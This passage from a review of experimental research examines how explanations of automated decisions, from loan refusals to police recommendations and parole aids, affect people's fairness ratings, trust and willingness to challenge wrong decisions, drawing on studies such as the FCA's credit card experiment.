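The empty phrase raised fairness ratings, much as empty reasons raised trust in the nutrition app. For automated decisions, though, it raised them only about a quarter as much as the causal reason did. Nieuwenhuizen and colleagues' suggestion therefore seems partly right. People give an authority some credit for offering any explanation, but considerably more for one that addresses the case it is deciding.

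The specific letters were also longer, so people may just have thought more effort went into them. The ratings for the general rule count against this explanation. The rule was longer and more informative than the empty phrase, but people rated the two about the same when a human had decided. In the university case, they rated a human decision as less fair with the general rule than with the empty phrase, perhaps because a rule that isn't applied to the student's own record draws attention to what the letter leaves out.

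Specific reasons also helped automated decisions more than human ones. Without any explanation, people rated automated decisions more than half a point lower than human ones. With a causal or counterfactual reason, the gap shrank to about 0.2 points, and in the university case it almost disappeared. People may assume that a human official has looked at the file but want evidence that a machine has. The authority had the same power whether a human or a machine decided, so the experiment compares kinds of decision-maker rather than levels of power.

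Two features of the experiment limit what we can conclude about justice. Henning and Langenbach asked separately about the fairness of the outcome and of the applicant's treatment, but the answers correlated so strongly (0.88) that they averaged them. Participants evidently distinguished the two less sharply than the theory does. They also had no way to check whether the daycare centres were really full, so a letter that falsely said so would presumably have added the same 1.22 points.

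### Several explanations side by side

In 2018, Binns and colleagues compared four ways of explaining automated decisions to members of the public. In a car insurance example, a driver called Sarah did not qualify for the cheapest price. One explanation listed how much each factor had counted for or against her. Another gave the changes that would have qualified her, such as driving less at night. A third gave the share of drivers like her who qualified, and the fourth described Claire, a previous customer with a similar record who had an accident the following year.

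When each participant saw only one style of explanation, the style rarely made a significant difference to how fair they thought the decisions were. The differences were clear in another experiment, where 65 people saw all four styles applied to the same person. They tended to judge decisions explained by a similar past case as less fair, especially compared with explanations that said what would have changed the result. The experiments compared the styles only with one another, so they don't show whether explaining a decision was better than giving no explanation.

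Binns and colleagues interviewed 19 people as they worked through such cases, and their answers suggest why the explanation based on a past case, Claire's, was unpopular. Some objected to judging anyone by what others had done, and one said that a person who resembled a failed employee might still succeed. The paper's title comes from a similar complaint about statistics. Of the four styles, citing a past case perhaps shows most clearly that the system generalises from other people. If the system does work that way, an explanation that makes it seem less fair may help applicants.

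An experiment that shows each person several explanations will tend to find larger differences than most refused applicants would feel. An applicant who gets one letter from one bank is like the participants who saw a single style, and can't compare explanations unless they apply to other banks.

### How much to tell a refused borrower

In *There Is Not Enough Information*, Schoeffer, Kuehl and Machowski (2022) varied how much they told people about a loan refusal. They trained a model on a public dataset of home loan decisions and showed 397 people applicants the model had refused. One group learned only that the company had refused the loan. A second group also saw the factors the system had considered, such as income and credit history, along with the applicant's details. A third saw the same information and a ranking of the factors by importance. A fourth saw all of this and three changes,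 any one of which would have reversed the decision.

Participants rated from 1 to 5 whether they had received adequate information and whether the system was trustworthy.

| Information given | Felt adequately informed | Thought the system trustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal only | 2.71 | 3.01 |
| Factors | 2.93 | 3.10 |
| Factors and ranking | 3.30 | 3.43 |
| Factors, ranking and changes | 3.68 | 3.51 |

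From the top row to the bottom, people's sense of being informed rose by about 0.9 standard deviations, conventionally a large effect, and perceived trustworthiness rose by about 0.5, a medium one. Most of the gain in perceived trustworthiness came by the third row. Adding the three changes made people feel better informed but didn't significantly increase their trust.

Listing the factors alone did not significantly raise either rating. The study's design may partly explain this. The group in the top row was not told that a machine had made the decision, while all the others were. People tend to rate automated decisions as less fair, so learning that a machine had decided may have offset some of the benefit of the list.

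Schoeffer and colleagues also estimated that more information increased trust overall. It made people feel better informed (a coefficient of 0.37), and people who felt better informed trusted the system more (0.78), which gives a positive effect of about 0.29 (0.37 × 0.78). But among people who felt equally well informed, those who had received more information trusted the system slightly less (−0.09), which brings the total effect to about 0.20.

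Some people may have disliked what they learned, which would explain the small negative effect. The ranking showed that the system took gender into account, though it came last, and one participant called this unfair and wanted to know how much difference it made. Other studies have found that more information can make people react worse. Schoeffer and colleagues cite work by Min Kyung Lee and colleagues in which some people thought an algorithm less fair once they understood it, because it applied a different idea of fairness from theirs. They also cite research on automated job interviews which suggested that employers could avoid bad reactions by withholding some details, though it is hard to see why applicants would want that.

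The participants judged what had happened to somebody else. Their average age was under 26 and almost half were students, so many had probably never applied for a home loan. The model was only about 80% accurate, so some of the refusals they saw may have been mistakes, but the experiment varied only how much participants learned about the refusals.

### Advice for the next application

If an applicant can't change a decision, she may care less about why the bank made it than about what to do now. Langer and Valera tested this in *Leveraging Actionable Explanations to Improve People's Reactions to AI-based Decisions*. They asked 138 people to imagine applying for a home loan at five banks that used AI and being refused by all of them. The five refusal letters differed in a single phrase. One gave no reason. Two attributed the refusal to the applicant's bank balance or monthly income. The last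 two advised that a 10% higher income or a 10% smaller loan would improve the applicant's chances.

After each letter, participants rated it on several five-point scales. The table averages the two letters that blamed a factor.

| Letter | Gave them something to act on | Decision was fair | Bank was attractive |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reason | 1.71 | 2.08 | 2.04 |
| Factor to blame | 3.12 | 2.97 | 2.72 |
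| Advice to raise income | 3.55 | 3.21 | 3.20 |
| Advice to borrow less | 3.94 | 3.37 | 3.00 |

Naming a factor in a five-word phrase raised the fairness rating by about 0.9 points, and replacing that phrase with advice raised it by only another 0.3. Even the highest-rated letter scored only a little above the midpoint of the scale, which is unsurprising because it was still a loan refusal.

Participants found it easier to act on the advice to borrow less than on the advice to earn more, as Langer and Valera had expected. But they liked the bank less for giving it, and the small rise in perceived fairness was not statistically significant. The researchers think, in hindsight, that people had imagined needing the money for a house, so advice to borrow less was of little use to them. Henning and Langenbach found something similar in the daycare case. The counterfactual letter in effect told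 the mother that she should have looked further from home, when she had wanted somewhere within walking distance, and people thought it less fair than a letter saying that the centres were full. Counterfactual reasons did no worse than causal ones in the other two cases. People seem to welcome advice on how to get a different decision unless it means giving up what they applied for.

The effects in Langer and Valera's table may be too large. Each participant read all five letters, which Binns and colleagues' results suggest makes people more sensitive to differences between them. Reading all five also makes it fairly obvious what the researchers are interested in. The advice contained more information about the system than the letters that blamed a factor, so people may have valued that information rather than the advice itself. On the other hand, Langer and Valera suspect that practical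 advice matters more to people who have actually been refused a loan than to people imagining it.

The advice might also turn out to be wrong. Langer and Valera point out this danger: a person who raises her income by 10%, reapplies and is refused again is likely to trust the bank less than if it had never explained its decision. Participants gave their ratings right after each letter, before any imagined applicant could have found out whether the advice was right.

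### What rejected people remember

*What Type of Explanation Do Rejected Job Applicants Want?* (2022) asked people about their own experiences of being rejected by employers. Many had received no explanation or only a vague one, and they described frustration and disappointment. Some felt less inclined to apply to the same employer again. One had got to the interview stage for a job that seemed well within reach, but received only a stock rejection email.

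That reaction is hard to reconcile with how Henning and Langenbach's participants credited the phrase "applicable regulations". A stock phrase may seem courteous to somebody reading about a stranger's daycare application but insulting to somebody who has prepared for an interview. The comparison is loose, because the job applicants weren't randomly assigned to different letters and most had no better explanation to compare theirs with. Expectations also matter. One respondent, who had expected only a line about other applicants being more suitable, was untroubled by the lack of reasons and called it "business as usual".

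## Whether people given an explanation challenge wrong decisions

Accepting a rejection is fine if the decision was right, but someone has to challenge it if it was a mistake. An explanation might help the rejected person do so or discourage them from trying.

People can understand a decision and still lack what they need to dispute it. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) gives the example of a woman who learns that a lender refused her because of her short credit history and high debts relative to her income. She knows the reasons but has no evidence that the refusal was wrong. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) points out that advice on how to qualify next time assumes the refusal was right. A person contesting the refusal might instead object that the lender counted her neighbours' defaults against her. Some information that doesn't explain a decision still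 helps people contest it, and *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) gives the model's uncertainty as an example.

### Five credit card applications

In February 2025, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's financial services regulator, published the largest experiment on this question, *Credit where credit is due* (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked 8,860 UK adults to imagine applying for a credit card. For each of five applications, participants read a profile of the applicant, which they were to treat as true, and then a letter from the lender with the result and an explanation. They could accept the decision, challenge it or say they didn't know. They earned money for each correct answer, and the researchers warned them that the algorithm could make errors.

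The algorithm was a simple decision tree that predicted whether someone would miss a payment in the next 12 months. It correctly accepted one applicant, correctly refused another and wrongly refused three. In one of the wrong refusals, it counted a debt collection account that the applicant had never had. In another, a single debt collection account was its only basis for refusing an applicant who earned £180,000 a year. In the last, it ignored an income of £280,000.

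Each participant saw one of four kinds of letter throughout:

- The data letter listed six pieces of information that the algorithm could use, with their sources and the averages for past applicants. It did not say which ones mattered.
- The factors letter listed only what the algorithm had used, how important each item was, and whether it had helped or hurt the application.
- The combined letter added sources and averages to the factors letter.
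- The rule letter added to the combined letter the exact rule that had produced the decision.

The table gives the percentage of participants who judged each decision correctly, followed by two of their opinions. Some differences are a point off because of rounding.

| | Data | Factors | Combined | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right acceptance | 96% | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| Right refusal | 94% | 95% | 93% | 93% |
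| Wrong refusal: false data | 92% | 95% | 95% | 93% |
| Wrong refusal: one factor decided | 77% | 71% | 71% | 59% |
| Wrong refusal: income ignored | 51% | 40% | 36% | 31% |
| All five decisions | 82% | 79% | 78% | 75% |
| Felt they had enough information | 62% | 74% | 76% | 79% |
| Felt confident about disagreeing | 72% | 78% | 77% | 76% |

Participants who learned how the algorithm weighed the data were 3 to 7 percentage points less accurate overall in judging its decisions. Nearly everyone noticed the false data, whichever letter they read. The drop in accuracy came from the other two mistakes, which were in the algorithm's logic. Participants who learned how it weighed the data were 6 to 18 points less likely to challenge the refusal based on one factor, and 11 to 20 points less likely to challenge the refusal that ignored income.

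These figures give a rough estimate of how well people told wrong refusals from right ones. With the data letter, an average of 73% of participants challenged the wrong refusals and at most 6% challenged the right one, a gap of at least 67 points. With the rule letter, the figures were 61% and 7%, a gap of 54 points. The rule letter reduced challenges to wrong refusals but not to the right one, which almost everyone accepted with either letter.

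Whether a real lender's customers would lose out depends on which mistakes the lender makes. With the factors letter, people detected false data about 2 points more often and the two mistakes in logic an average of about 9 points less often. If the two logic mistakes were equally common, the letter would lead people to challenge more wrong refusals overall only if at least about four in five wrong refusals came from false data.

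### Checking the rule instead of questioning it

The letters in the FCA's *Annex. Credit where credit is due* (2025) suggest how a stated rule could mislead people. One applicant earned £180,000, had no late payments and was using 11% of her credit limit, compared with an average of 38%. She also had one debt collection account from the past two years.

The data letter listed all this beside the averages, so a reader could compare her income with the typical £43,166 and wonder why the lender had refused her. The rule letter listed only the debt collection account, called it the most important information, and said the lender rejected anyone with more than 0.5 such accounts in that period.

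A careful reader of the rule letter might confirm from her profile that she has one debt collection account, see that the rule is to reject anyone with more than 0.5, and conclude that the lender was right to reject her. These checks are correct, but they show only that the algorithm followed its rule. To find the mistake, the reader would have to ask whether one debt collection account should outweigh everything else about her, and nothing in the letter prompts that question.

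The rule letter about the false data gave the same explanation, with the same single factor and rule. The only difference was that this applicant's profile showed no debt collection account. A reader checking the letter against the profile would find the error at the first step, and 93% of participants challenged the decision. When the account was real and the rule was the problem, 59% did.

Belton and colleagues offer two hypotheses. The first is that people spot simple errors more easily when they have less to read. In the false-data case, the letters that listed only the factors used had one row instead of six. The second is that an explanation of the algorithm's logic acts as confirmation, because people check whether the algorithm followed that logic and stop asking whether the logic is any good. They may defer to the algorithm on what the rule should be.

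The second hypothesis fits the effect of the rule well. The combined letter and the rule letter differed only in the rule, and adding it cut challenges from 71% to 59% in one case and from 36% to 31% in the other. It is less clear why the factors letter and the combined letter did worse than the data letter. Only the data letter compared the applicant's income with the average, and the others left income out. Everyone could see her income in the profile, but people who read the other letters had less reason to think about it. A letter with both the rule and all six averages would help separate these explanations. Belton and colleagues acknowledge that they did not design the experiment to test why the letters had different effects.

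### Understanding, confidence and good reasons

Participants learned something from the longer explanations. When the researchers asked which change would most help an application, 67% of those who had read the data letter answered correctly, compared with 83% to 85% of the others. So people can better understand what an algorithm does and still be worse at noticing when it is wrong.

Participants understood the algorithm's role less well. All the letters said that it only helped staff find risky applications and did not decide alone. When asked to pick the right description of this process from a list, 46% of those who read the data letter and 34% of those who read the rule letter did so. A precise rule may make a decision look automatic. Many participants probably thought the algorithm had more power than the letters described, but the experiment did not vary that power.

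Belton and colleagues contrast the drop in accuracy with a rise in confidence of 4 to 6 points. The contrast is slightly weaker than it sounds, because people were asked how confident they would feel about disagreeing with a decision *if they thought it was wrong*. Someone could truthfully answer "very confident" and still fail to notice a wrong decision. The rise in people's sense of having enough information is more worrying, since it was largest among those who read the rule letter and judged worst.

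The letters also said that the lender would reconsider only if the applicant gave a valid reason, so participants who challenged a decision picked their reason from a list. For the false data, the factors letter helped more than the main results suggest. Among people who challenged, 69% gave the right reason after reading the data letter and 80% did after reading the factors letter. Multiplying these figures by the share of people who challenged shows that about 64% of all those who read the data letter, and 76% of those who read the factors letter, both challenged the decision and gave the right reason. For the ignored income, the same calculation gives 31% with the data letter and about half that with the factors letter (16%) and the rule letter (14%).

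### How far the FCA result reaches

Every group in the experiment received an explanation. Belton and colleagues thought it pointless to ask people to judge decisions they knew nothing about, so they used the data letter for comparison. The results therefore show that some explanations were worse than others, but they don't show that applicants would do better with none. A refusal without an explanation might have led to fewer justified challenges than any of the four letters.

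Whether the refusals were wrong is also debatable in the two cases of faulty logic. The researchers called a refusal wrong if it differed from their prediction about missed payments. The applicant who earned £280,000 had recently missed a payment, had paid off only 2% of her credit and was using 80% of her limit. A cautious person might reasonably have refused her a card, which may be why only half the participants objected even with the data letter.

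Each type of mistake also appeared in only one invented application, and the algorithm was much simpler than many real ones. Belton and colleagues warn against treating the results as a description of how lenders behave. A lender whose model uses 200 factors could not state its rule in a sentence, so its customers might not be tempted to check it in the same way.

Participants knew that mistakes were possible, three of the five decisions were wrong, and a challenge took one click. A real applicant may assume that the bank is right and have to find documents, write a letter and wait. Explanations might then matter less, because few people would challenge a decision whatever the explanation. They might instead matter more, because a plausible reason could be enough to make someone give up.

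### One more sentence for blocked customers

Tomaino, Abdulhalim and colleagues (2022) studied real customers in *Denied by an (unexplainable) algorithm*. They worked with an e-commerce platform whose algorithm blocked purchases when it classified the buyer as having too little money in their account. They distinguish mechanistic explanations, which describe how an algorithm reached its decision, from teleological ones, which give only the algorithm's purpose.

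*How to Appease Your Customers After Your Algorithm Rejects Them*, the researchers' own account of the study in INSEAD Knowledge, reports a sample of 16,399 blocked purchases, worth about $164 on average. The standard message said the company had blocked the purchase "due to customer-related issues". For every seventh purchase, the researchers added a sentence saying the company did this "to ensure the financial well-being of our customers".

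Every customer who got the standard message contacted customer support. Customers who also read about the purpose were 7.4% less likely to do so. One seventh of the sample is about 2,340 purchases, so the extra sentence prevented roughly 170 contacts. When customers contacted support, the company closed their inquiries nearly two hours sooner on average.

The study compared the explanation with an almost empty one rather than with none. MSI, a marketing research institute that hosted a talk on the study, describes the standard message as "placebic". The starting rate of 100% is also odd, since few companies hear from every customer they turn away. It may reflect how this company selected or recorded the cases. The effect might be very different at a company where one customer in 20 complains.

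### Satisfied customers or lost redress?

Tomaino and colleagues think the added sentence made rejection easier to accept. Their best evidence is that customers who read it completed their purchases at least as often, even though fewer contacted support. If the sentence had discouraged people from getting wrongful blocks lifted, completed purchases should have fallen.

But purchases might have fallen by too little for the study to detect. If support staff would have let through one in ten of the 170 customers who did not get in touch, there would have been 17 fewer purchases out of 2,340, a drop of about 0.7 percentage points that a study of this size could easily miss. The fall in contacts alone also can't show whether the customers who stopped complaining were the wrongly blocked ones.

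Another possible explanation is that the words "financial well-being" hinted that the problem was money, while the standard message gave customers no idea what was wrong. Some customers may have guessed that their balance was too low, added funds and bought the item without needing help. The sentence was meant to give only a purpose, but it would then have worked partly by hinting at the reason. The hint could also explain the shorter inquiries, if customers who still contacted support had a better idea of what to ask.

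All three possibilities look good to a company because each reduces the cost of customer support, but their effects on the customer are very different. According to the abstract of *Denied by an (Unexplainable) Algorithm*, explanations of purpose leave out information that might help customers reverse a denial or avoid the next one.

In a later online experiment, the researchers gave participants a test of visual perception and varied both the explanation of the result and whether participants could retake the test. Some learned where they had gone wrong, some got a general statement of purpose, and some got no explanation. When participants could retake the test, those who had learned where they went wrong were more satisfied and more likely to try again. When they could not, a statement of purpose satisfied them as much as learning where they went wrong, and either explanation was better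 than none.

This study comes closer than most to varying explanation and power together, although the stakes were low and retaking a test is not much like appealing a decision. People who can't change a result have little use for the details, so it makes sense that they don't miss them. But this means an institution can offer no appeal, explain its good intentions, and still find in surveys that people are as satisfied as if it had told them what went wrong.

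People accepted a worse explanation in another experiment. Tomaino and colleagues surprised participants with extra questions and told some of them that they had been singled out for more unpaid work. Participants still preferred this explanation to none. The researchers acknowledge that less forthcoming firms could use their findings to avoid real transparency.

### Adding an appeal or a human

If people are to challenge decisions, they need somewhere to take the challenge. Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, tested what an appeal adds to an explanation. They had 267 people read about Kim, whose application for a loan a bank had refused. Four things varied independently:

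- The bank either explained how much each factor had counted and what would have changed the result, or only listed the information it had asked for.
- The process was fully automated, or an employee checked cases where the algorithm was unsure.
- Kim had no appeal, could object and send new information to the same process, or could ask a different human to decide afresh.
- The loan was for a house or a holiday.

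Participants rated informational fairness (what the bank told Kim) and procedural fairness (how it decided). The explanation raised ratings of informational fairness, and the right to appeal raised ratings of procedural fairness. The two kinds of appeal had about the same effect. Neither the human check nor the purpose of the loan affected these ratings.

Yurrita and colleagues had expected an appeal to matter more, or at least differently, when Kim also had an explanation. They found no sign of this, and the data were about 13 times as probable if the two did not interact as if they did. The explanation and the appeal therefore contribute separately to people's opinions. An appeal may contribute more to the overall impression, since a one-point rise in procedural fairness went with a 0.87-point rise in overall fairness, compared with 0.27 for informational fairness. These are correlations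 between ratings that the same people gave within a few minutes, so they are only a rough guide.

In practice, an appeal and an explanation surely do interact, because an applicant who doesn't know why the bank refused her has little to put in an appeal. But the participants didn't have to write an appeal. They judged Kim's formal right to one, and a useless right to appeal can seem as fair as a useful one.

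Participants saw Kim as fairly powerless even with an appeal. On a scale from −3 to 3, they rated Kim's chance to express views at −1.84 without an appeal, −0.81 with an appeal to the same process and −0.65 with an appeal to a new human. They also rated Kim's influence over the outcome below zero in all three groups. Yurrita and colleagues mention an earlier experiment by Vaccaro and colleagues in which none of several appeal designs made decisions seem fairer, so the benefit of appeals may depend on the setting.

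The result for human oversight is more surprising, since 75 of the 267 participants asked for more human involvement when they could comment freely. The oversight in the experiment may have been too weak to satisfy them, because an employee looked only at cases where the algorithm was unsure, and participants could not tell whether anyone had looked at Kim's case.

People may also want a human reviewer for reasons other than accuracy. Lyons, Miller and Velloso (2023), in *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review*, found that people with a stronger desire for control over their lives more strongly preferred human reviewers. They theorise that a human seems easier to influence than an algorithm, and so offers a better chance of a favourable result. If so, applicants with weak cases would have as much reason to want a human reviewer as applicants with strong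 ones.

Before the main experiment, Yurrita and colleagues asked 58 other people what they would want to contest about a refused home loan. The most common answer, from 28 of them, was the factors behind the decision and how much each one counted. The FCA's participants challenged these parts of a decision less often once a letter had spelled them out. Seeing an algorithm's logic seems to make some people accept it without question, even though people say they would dispute it.

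*Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Yurrita, Balayn and Gadiraju, 2023) proposes explaining the choices behind a system as well as its output. Developers would record why they chose particular data and goals, and give those reasons to the people affected. The applicant who earned £180,000 would then learn why the lender lets one debt collection account decide the outcome, and could challenge that reason. She might also find it convincing and drop a good case. The proposal is untested, and the FCA's results are a reason to test it on wrong decisions before relying on it.

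## People who apply a system and people subject to it

Most experiments so far have studied only people who could overrule a system or only people who couldn't, so comparing loan officers with applicants means comparing separate studies. Those studies also differ in who took part, what they did and what they stood to lose. One of the closer matches comes from the Dutch police, where researchers tested explanations on both officers and the public.

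### Police officers and the public

Selten and colleagues gave 124 Dutch police officers a mock system modelled on one that the police were developing. Officers read about a burglary, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing, and for each chose between two places to intercept the fleeing suspects. The system recommended one of the two. Based on interviews with other officers, the researchers expected most participants to favour a particular place in each case. For the cash machine robbery, this was the place near the motorway, because such robbers usually escape in fast cars. The system recommended either the place they were expected to favour or the other one, with or without a one-sentence reason.

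Officers then rated their trust in the recommendation from 1 to 7.

| Recommended place | No reason | With a reason |
|---|---|---|
| The one officers favour | 5.26 | 5.25 |
| The other one | 4.73 | 4.98 |

Officers trusted recommendations more when they matched their own judgement, by about 0.38 points. Trust was about 0.13 points higher when the system gave reasons, but this difference was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −0.13 to 0.40). The interval is still compatible with a modest benefit of up to a third of a standard deviation. The only visible gain from reasons came when the system contradicted the officers, which is when they would most need a reason to trust it, but the sample was too small to show whether that pattern is real.

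Selten and colleagues describe the officers' preference for advice that matched their own views as confirmation bias, but it may also have been good judgement. The officers knew something about how suspects flee and nothing about this system's record, so advice that contradicted their experience gave them a reason to doubt the system. Because the scenarios had no right answer, the experiment can't show whether the officers were being stubborn or discerning.

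The evidence on what officers did is weaker. Selten and colleagues conclude that officers follow recommendations that match their judgement, but the test they report links following to trust, not to the match itself. They estimate that an officer who rated trust at 4 went to the recommended place about 52% of the time, and one who rated it at 6 about 63% of the time. An officer who already favoured the motorway also isn't deferring to the system by going there when it recommends it. Comparison with a group that received no recommendation could have shown how much the advice changed officers' choices, but the researchers left that group out because it tested none of their hypotheses.

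By contrast, explanations from the Dutch police's fraud-reporting tool raised trust among members of the public and made them more likely to follow its advice. The two studies differ in much besides power, so they don't establish that explanations persuade people subject to a system but not people who apply it.

| | Police officers | Members of the public |
|---|---|---|
| People tested | 124 | 717 and 1,005 |
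| Task | Choose where to intercept suspects | Decide whether to report an online fraud |
| Expertise | Training and experience in the task | Usually none |
| Opinion beforehand | A view on where suspects flee | An intention to file a report |
| Stakes in the scenario | An arrest | Their own money |
| If they ignore the advice | They go to the other place | The police receive the report and decide what to do |

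Sample size alone could account for the contrast. Explanations might raise trust by the same modest amount in both groups, and a study of 717 people could detect that effect where a study of 124 could not. Expertise could also account for it. An officer can compare a recommendation with what she already knows, so a sentence of explanation adds little, while someone who doesn't know how the police assess web shops has little besides the explanation to judge it by.

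The difference in power is smaller than it looks, because people could file a report whatever the tool advised. The contrast gives a police force good reason not to assume that explanations that reassure the public will also sway its officers, but it is very weak evidence that power explains the different responses.

### Retired officers and lay people

A better comparison would change one of these differences at a time. Mehrotra, van Delden and colleagues (2025), in *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system*, came close to doing this for expertise by giving the same mock predictive-policing system to 12 retired Dutch officers and 180 lay people. All of them played an officer deciding where to send a patrol and could overrule the system, so their position was the same.

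In each of eight rounds, participants read investigation notes, picked one of four hotspots on a map, saw the AI's pick and made a final choice. Some saw only the AI's pick, while others also got an explanation in text, pictures or both. The explanation covered the AI's confidence, how much each factor contributed and a similar past case.

The retired officers who got both text and pictures rated their trust at 61 on average, on a scale from −100 to 100, compared with 41 for the other officers. Only 12 officers were split among four groups, so the average of 61 comes from about three people. Among the lay people, explanations made no significant difference to trust, although they rated pictures, with or without text, as more useful than no explanation. No format helped the officers or the lay people judge when the system deserved their trust.

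Neither group did well. The officers chose the right hotspot in about four of the eight rounds, and the lay people in about three. Always following the AI would have produced four right answers, and always following the notes would have produced five. The researchers had fixed the right answers in advance to produce a set mix of good and bad advice, so participants may have had little basis for telling the two apart. Twelve lay people said they went along with the AI when an explanation was too hard to follow, which fits the cost-benefit account of checking.

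Explanations didn't raise trust among these lay people, so a lack of expertise probably isn't enough to explain why explanations raised trust among the fraud tool's users. Power could explain the difference, since the lay people were sending patrols rather than asking the police for help. But they also had a different task and longer explanations, and their scenario didn't involve their own money.

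Some of the retired officers objected to using such a system at all. One, who had rated their prior trust in such systems at 2 out of 10, wrote that AI in predictive policing was fundamentally wrong. Even a clear explanation of why the AI picked hotspot B can't address that objection.

### Loan officers who prefer not to know

Both police studies showed people the explanation. A bank loan officer may have to click to see one, and may have reasons not to.

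Chan (2026), in *Preference for Explainable AI*, tested this with real $10,000 loans from a private US lender. Participants acted as loan officers and considered two unemployed borrowers. An AI had classed one as low risk and the other as high risk. Chan's plan for the study, *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (2025), treats approving only one borrower as accepting the AI's recommendation and approving both as overruling it. Some participants received a fixed bonus of 50 cents, while others received $1 if the loan was repaid, according to a summary of the paper by the research library Altiorem.

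*Explanations on Mute*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, reports that about 80% of participants chose to see the AI's risk prediction, but only about 45% chose to see an explanation of it. Participants whose bonus depended on repayment were more likely than the others to look at the prediction, but 8.8 percentage points more likely to avoid the explanation. The gap was about 10 points when participants had a hint that the explanation might involve race and gender. It nearly vanished when an arbitrary detail, such as whether a phone number was odd or even, replaced the borrowers' race and gender. Participants therefore seem to have avoided learning something that would have made the profitable choice uncomfortable, rather than just saving themselves some reading.

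When explanations revealed that the AI had penalised a borrower for race or gender, participants were 7.4 percentage points more likely to treat the two borrowers equally. Altiorem reports this as a relative rise of 40.6%, which implies an increase from about 18% to about 26%. Most participants who learned of the penalty still went along with it.

Other participants could pay a small sum to cut the bonus of someone who had accepted a biased recommendation. They imposed penalties about 51% higher on people who had chosen not to find out whether race and gender had affected the recommendation. Avoiding that information may make a loan officer feel less guilty, but other people don't seem to excuse it.

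Chan also found a more innocent reason for neglecting explanations, which is that people can fail to see how useful one would be. In a second experiment, participants judged a loan that an AI had labelled high risk, possibly because of a two-year gap in the borrower's employment. They said how much they would pay to learn whether the gap was the reason for the label, then learned privately that the borrower had spent those two years earning a professional certificate. This made the explanation more valuable, because if the gap was the reason, they now knew the label was misleading. But the amount they would pay fell by 25.6%. It rose, by 23.7%, only when Chan walked them through the reasoning.

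These experiments varied the explanation and the pay of the person applying the system, but they didn't vary the system's power or include borrowers as subjects. They also measured fairness more than the ability to catch mistakes, since the AI could have been right about who was more likely to default. Still, they suggest that applicants and loan officers have different incentives to read an explanation, which trust ratings would miss. An applicant who suspects that a bank marked her down for her gender has good reason to read it, while a loan officer whose bonus depends on repayment has a reason to avoid it, even though the officer is the one who can overrule the decision that day.

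### Noticing bias and repeating it

An earlier experiment suggests that reading the explanation may not help the applicant either. In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023) deliberately built lending models biased against women. One model used the applicant's gender, and another used the applicant's college as a proxy, or stand-in, for gender, so that attending a women's college counted against her.

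The researchers asked 350 people to predict whether applicants would repay on time. In each set of ten, the AI predicted on-time repayment for three of five men but only two of five women. Some participants also saw a chart of how much each feature counted for or against the applicant.

When the chart showed gender, people rated the AI as less fair, by about 0.9 points on a five-point scale. They still accepted 13 percentage points fewer women than people who saw no chart did, while their acceptance of men did not change significantly. When the chart showed college instead, people did not notice the unfairness, and they accepted 7 percentage points fewer women.

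Participants' comments suggest how this happened. Without a chart, some judged colleges by their own idea of prestige. With a chart, some gave the AI's reason as if it were their own, writing that an applicant had gone to a bad college when the AI had marked a women's college down. Goyal and colleagues also cite a 2023 experiment by Wang and colleagues in which explanations led people to make less fair decisions even after they no longer saw the AI's predictions.

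Halfway through, the researchers told everyone that the AI had failed a standard test of equal treatment, and told some people which colleges were mostly for women. Among people who had the chart, acceptance of women then rose by 7 to 10 points. This roughly undid the harm, but people with both the chart and the warning treated women and men no more equally than people who had started with neither. Since everyone got some kind of warning, practice may account for part of the rise.

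The researchers counted a neutral answer as agreement with the AI, but some people answered neutrally because they had noticed the bias, so the figures may overstate how far people accepted it. The researchers had also created the link between gender and repayment themselves, so the scoring rewarded anyone who marked women down, and it was on this scoring that the charts appeared to make people more accurate. In all conditions, people's decisions remained fairer than the AI's.

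Chan found that people were more likely to overrule the AI after learning that it penalized applicants for their gender, while Goyal and colleagues found that charts showing such a penalty made people accept fewer women. The difference may be due to what each study asked. Goyal and colleagues asked for a prediction, and someone can believe that women in this data repay less often but still think it wrong to refuse them for that reason. Chan asked for a decision about real borrowers and let people approve both borrowers. A bank may therefore get less resistance to a biased model if it asks its officers to predict default than if it asks them whom to approve.

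### Parole decisions with a bias warning

A system can explain its own bias instead of its recommendation. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) had 48 Americans decide whether to parole offenders with invented profiles. Half the participants were Black and half white, with equal numbers of men and women. Each participant decided some cases alone, some with an AI's recommendation, and some with a recommendation and a chart showing how biased the AI was and which features caused the bias. The recommendations were right exactly half the time, and the researchers generated the charts at random, so neither gave any useful information about the case.

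The researchers measured how much each participant's accuracy differed between Black and white offenders, and between men and women, regardless of which group had the higher accuracy. These gaps shrank from one condition to the next, and Daish and colleagues conclude that the charts made people fairer.

The number of decisions also differed between conditions. With only four Black and four white offenders to judge, even an even-handed person will often be more accurate on one group by luck. The last row of the table shows the average gap that luck alone would produce for someone who is right 60% of the time about both groups, which is roughly the participants' accuracy.

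| | Alone | With AI advice | With advice and bias chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions per participant | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Accuracy gap by race | 27 points | 17 points | 11 points |
| Accuracy gap by sex | 24 points | 17 points | 11 points |
| Gap expected from luck | 27 points | 19 points | 14 points |

The gaps are no larger than those chance would produce, and they shrink at about the same rate. The race gaps in how often participants refused parole (27, 19 and 14 points) also match what chance would produce if participants refused parole in about half of all cases. This arithmetic suggests that the differing numbers of decisions could account for the whole result, although Daish and colleagues ran a simulation beforehand and found that they had no significant effect.

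In a comparison that doesn't depend on these gaps, participants agreed with the AI 59% of the time without the chart and 57% with it, a difference well within chance. They also found the system harder to use with the chart. Warning people about bias may still be a good idea, and Goyal and colleagues' results give it some support, but a fair test needs the same number of decisions in every condition.

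### An experiment that would isolate power

None of these studies varied both the explanation and the person's right to overrule the system. Of the studies that came closer to testing power, Ha and colleagues gave everyone an explanation, and Dong and colleagues let an AI control real pay but gave no explanations. A better experiment would randomly assign people from the same pool to four groups, with or without an explanation and with or without the right to overrule. All four groups would have the same system, task and planted errors.

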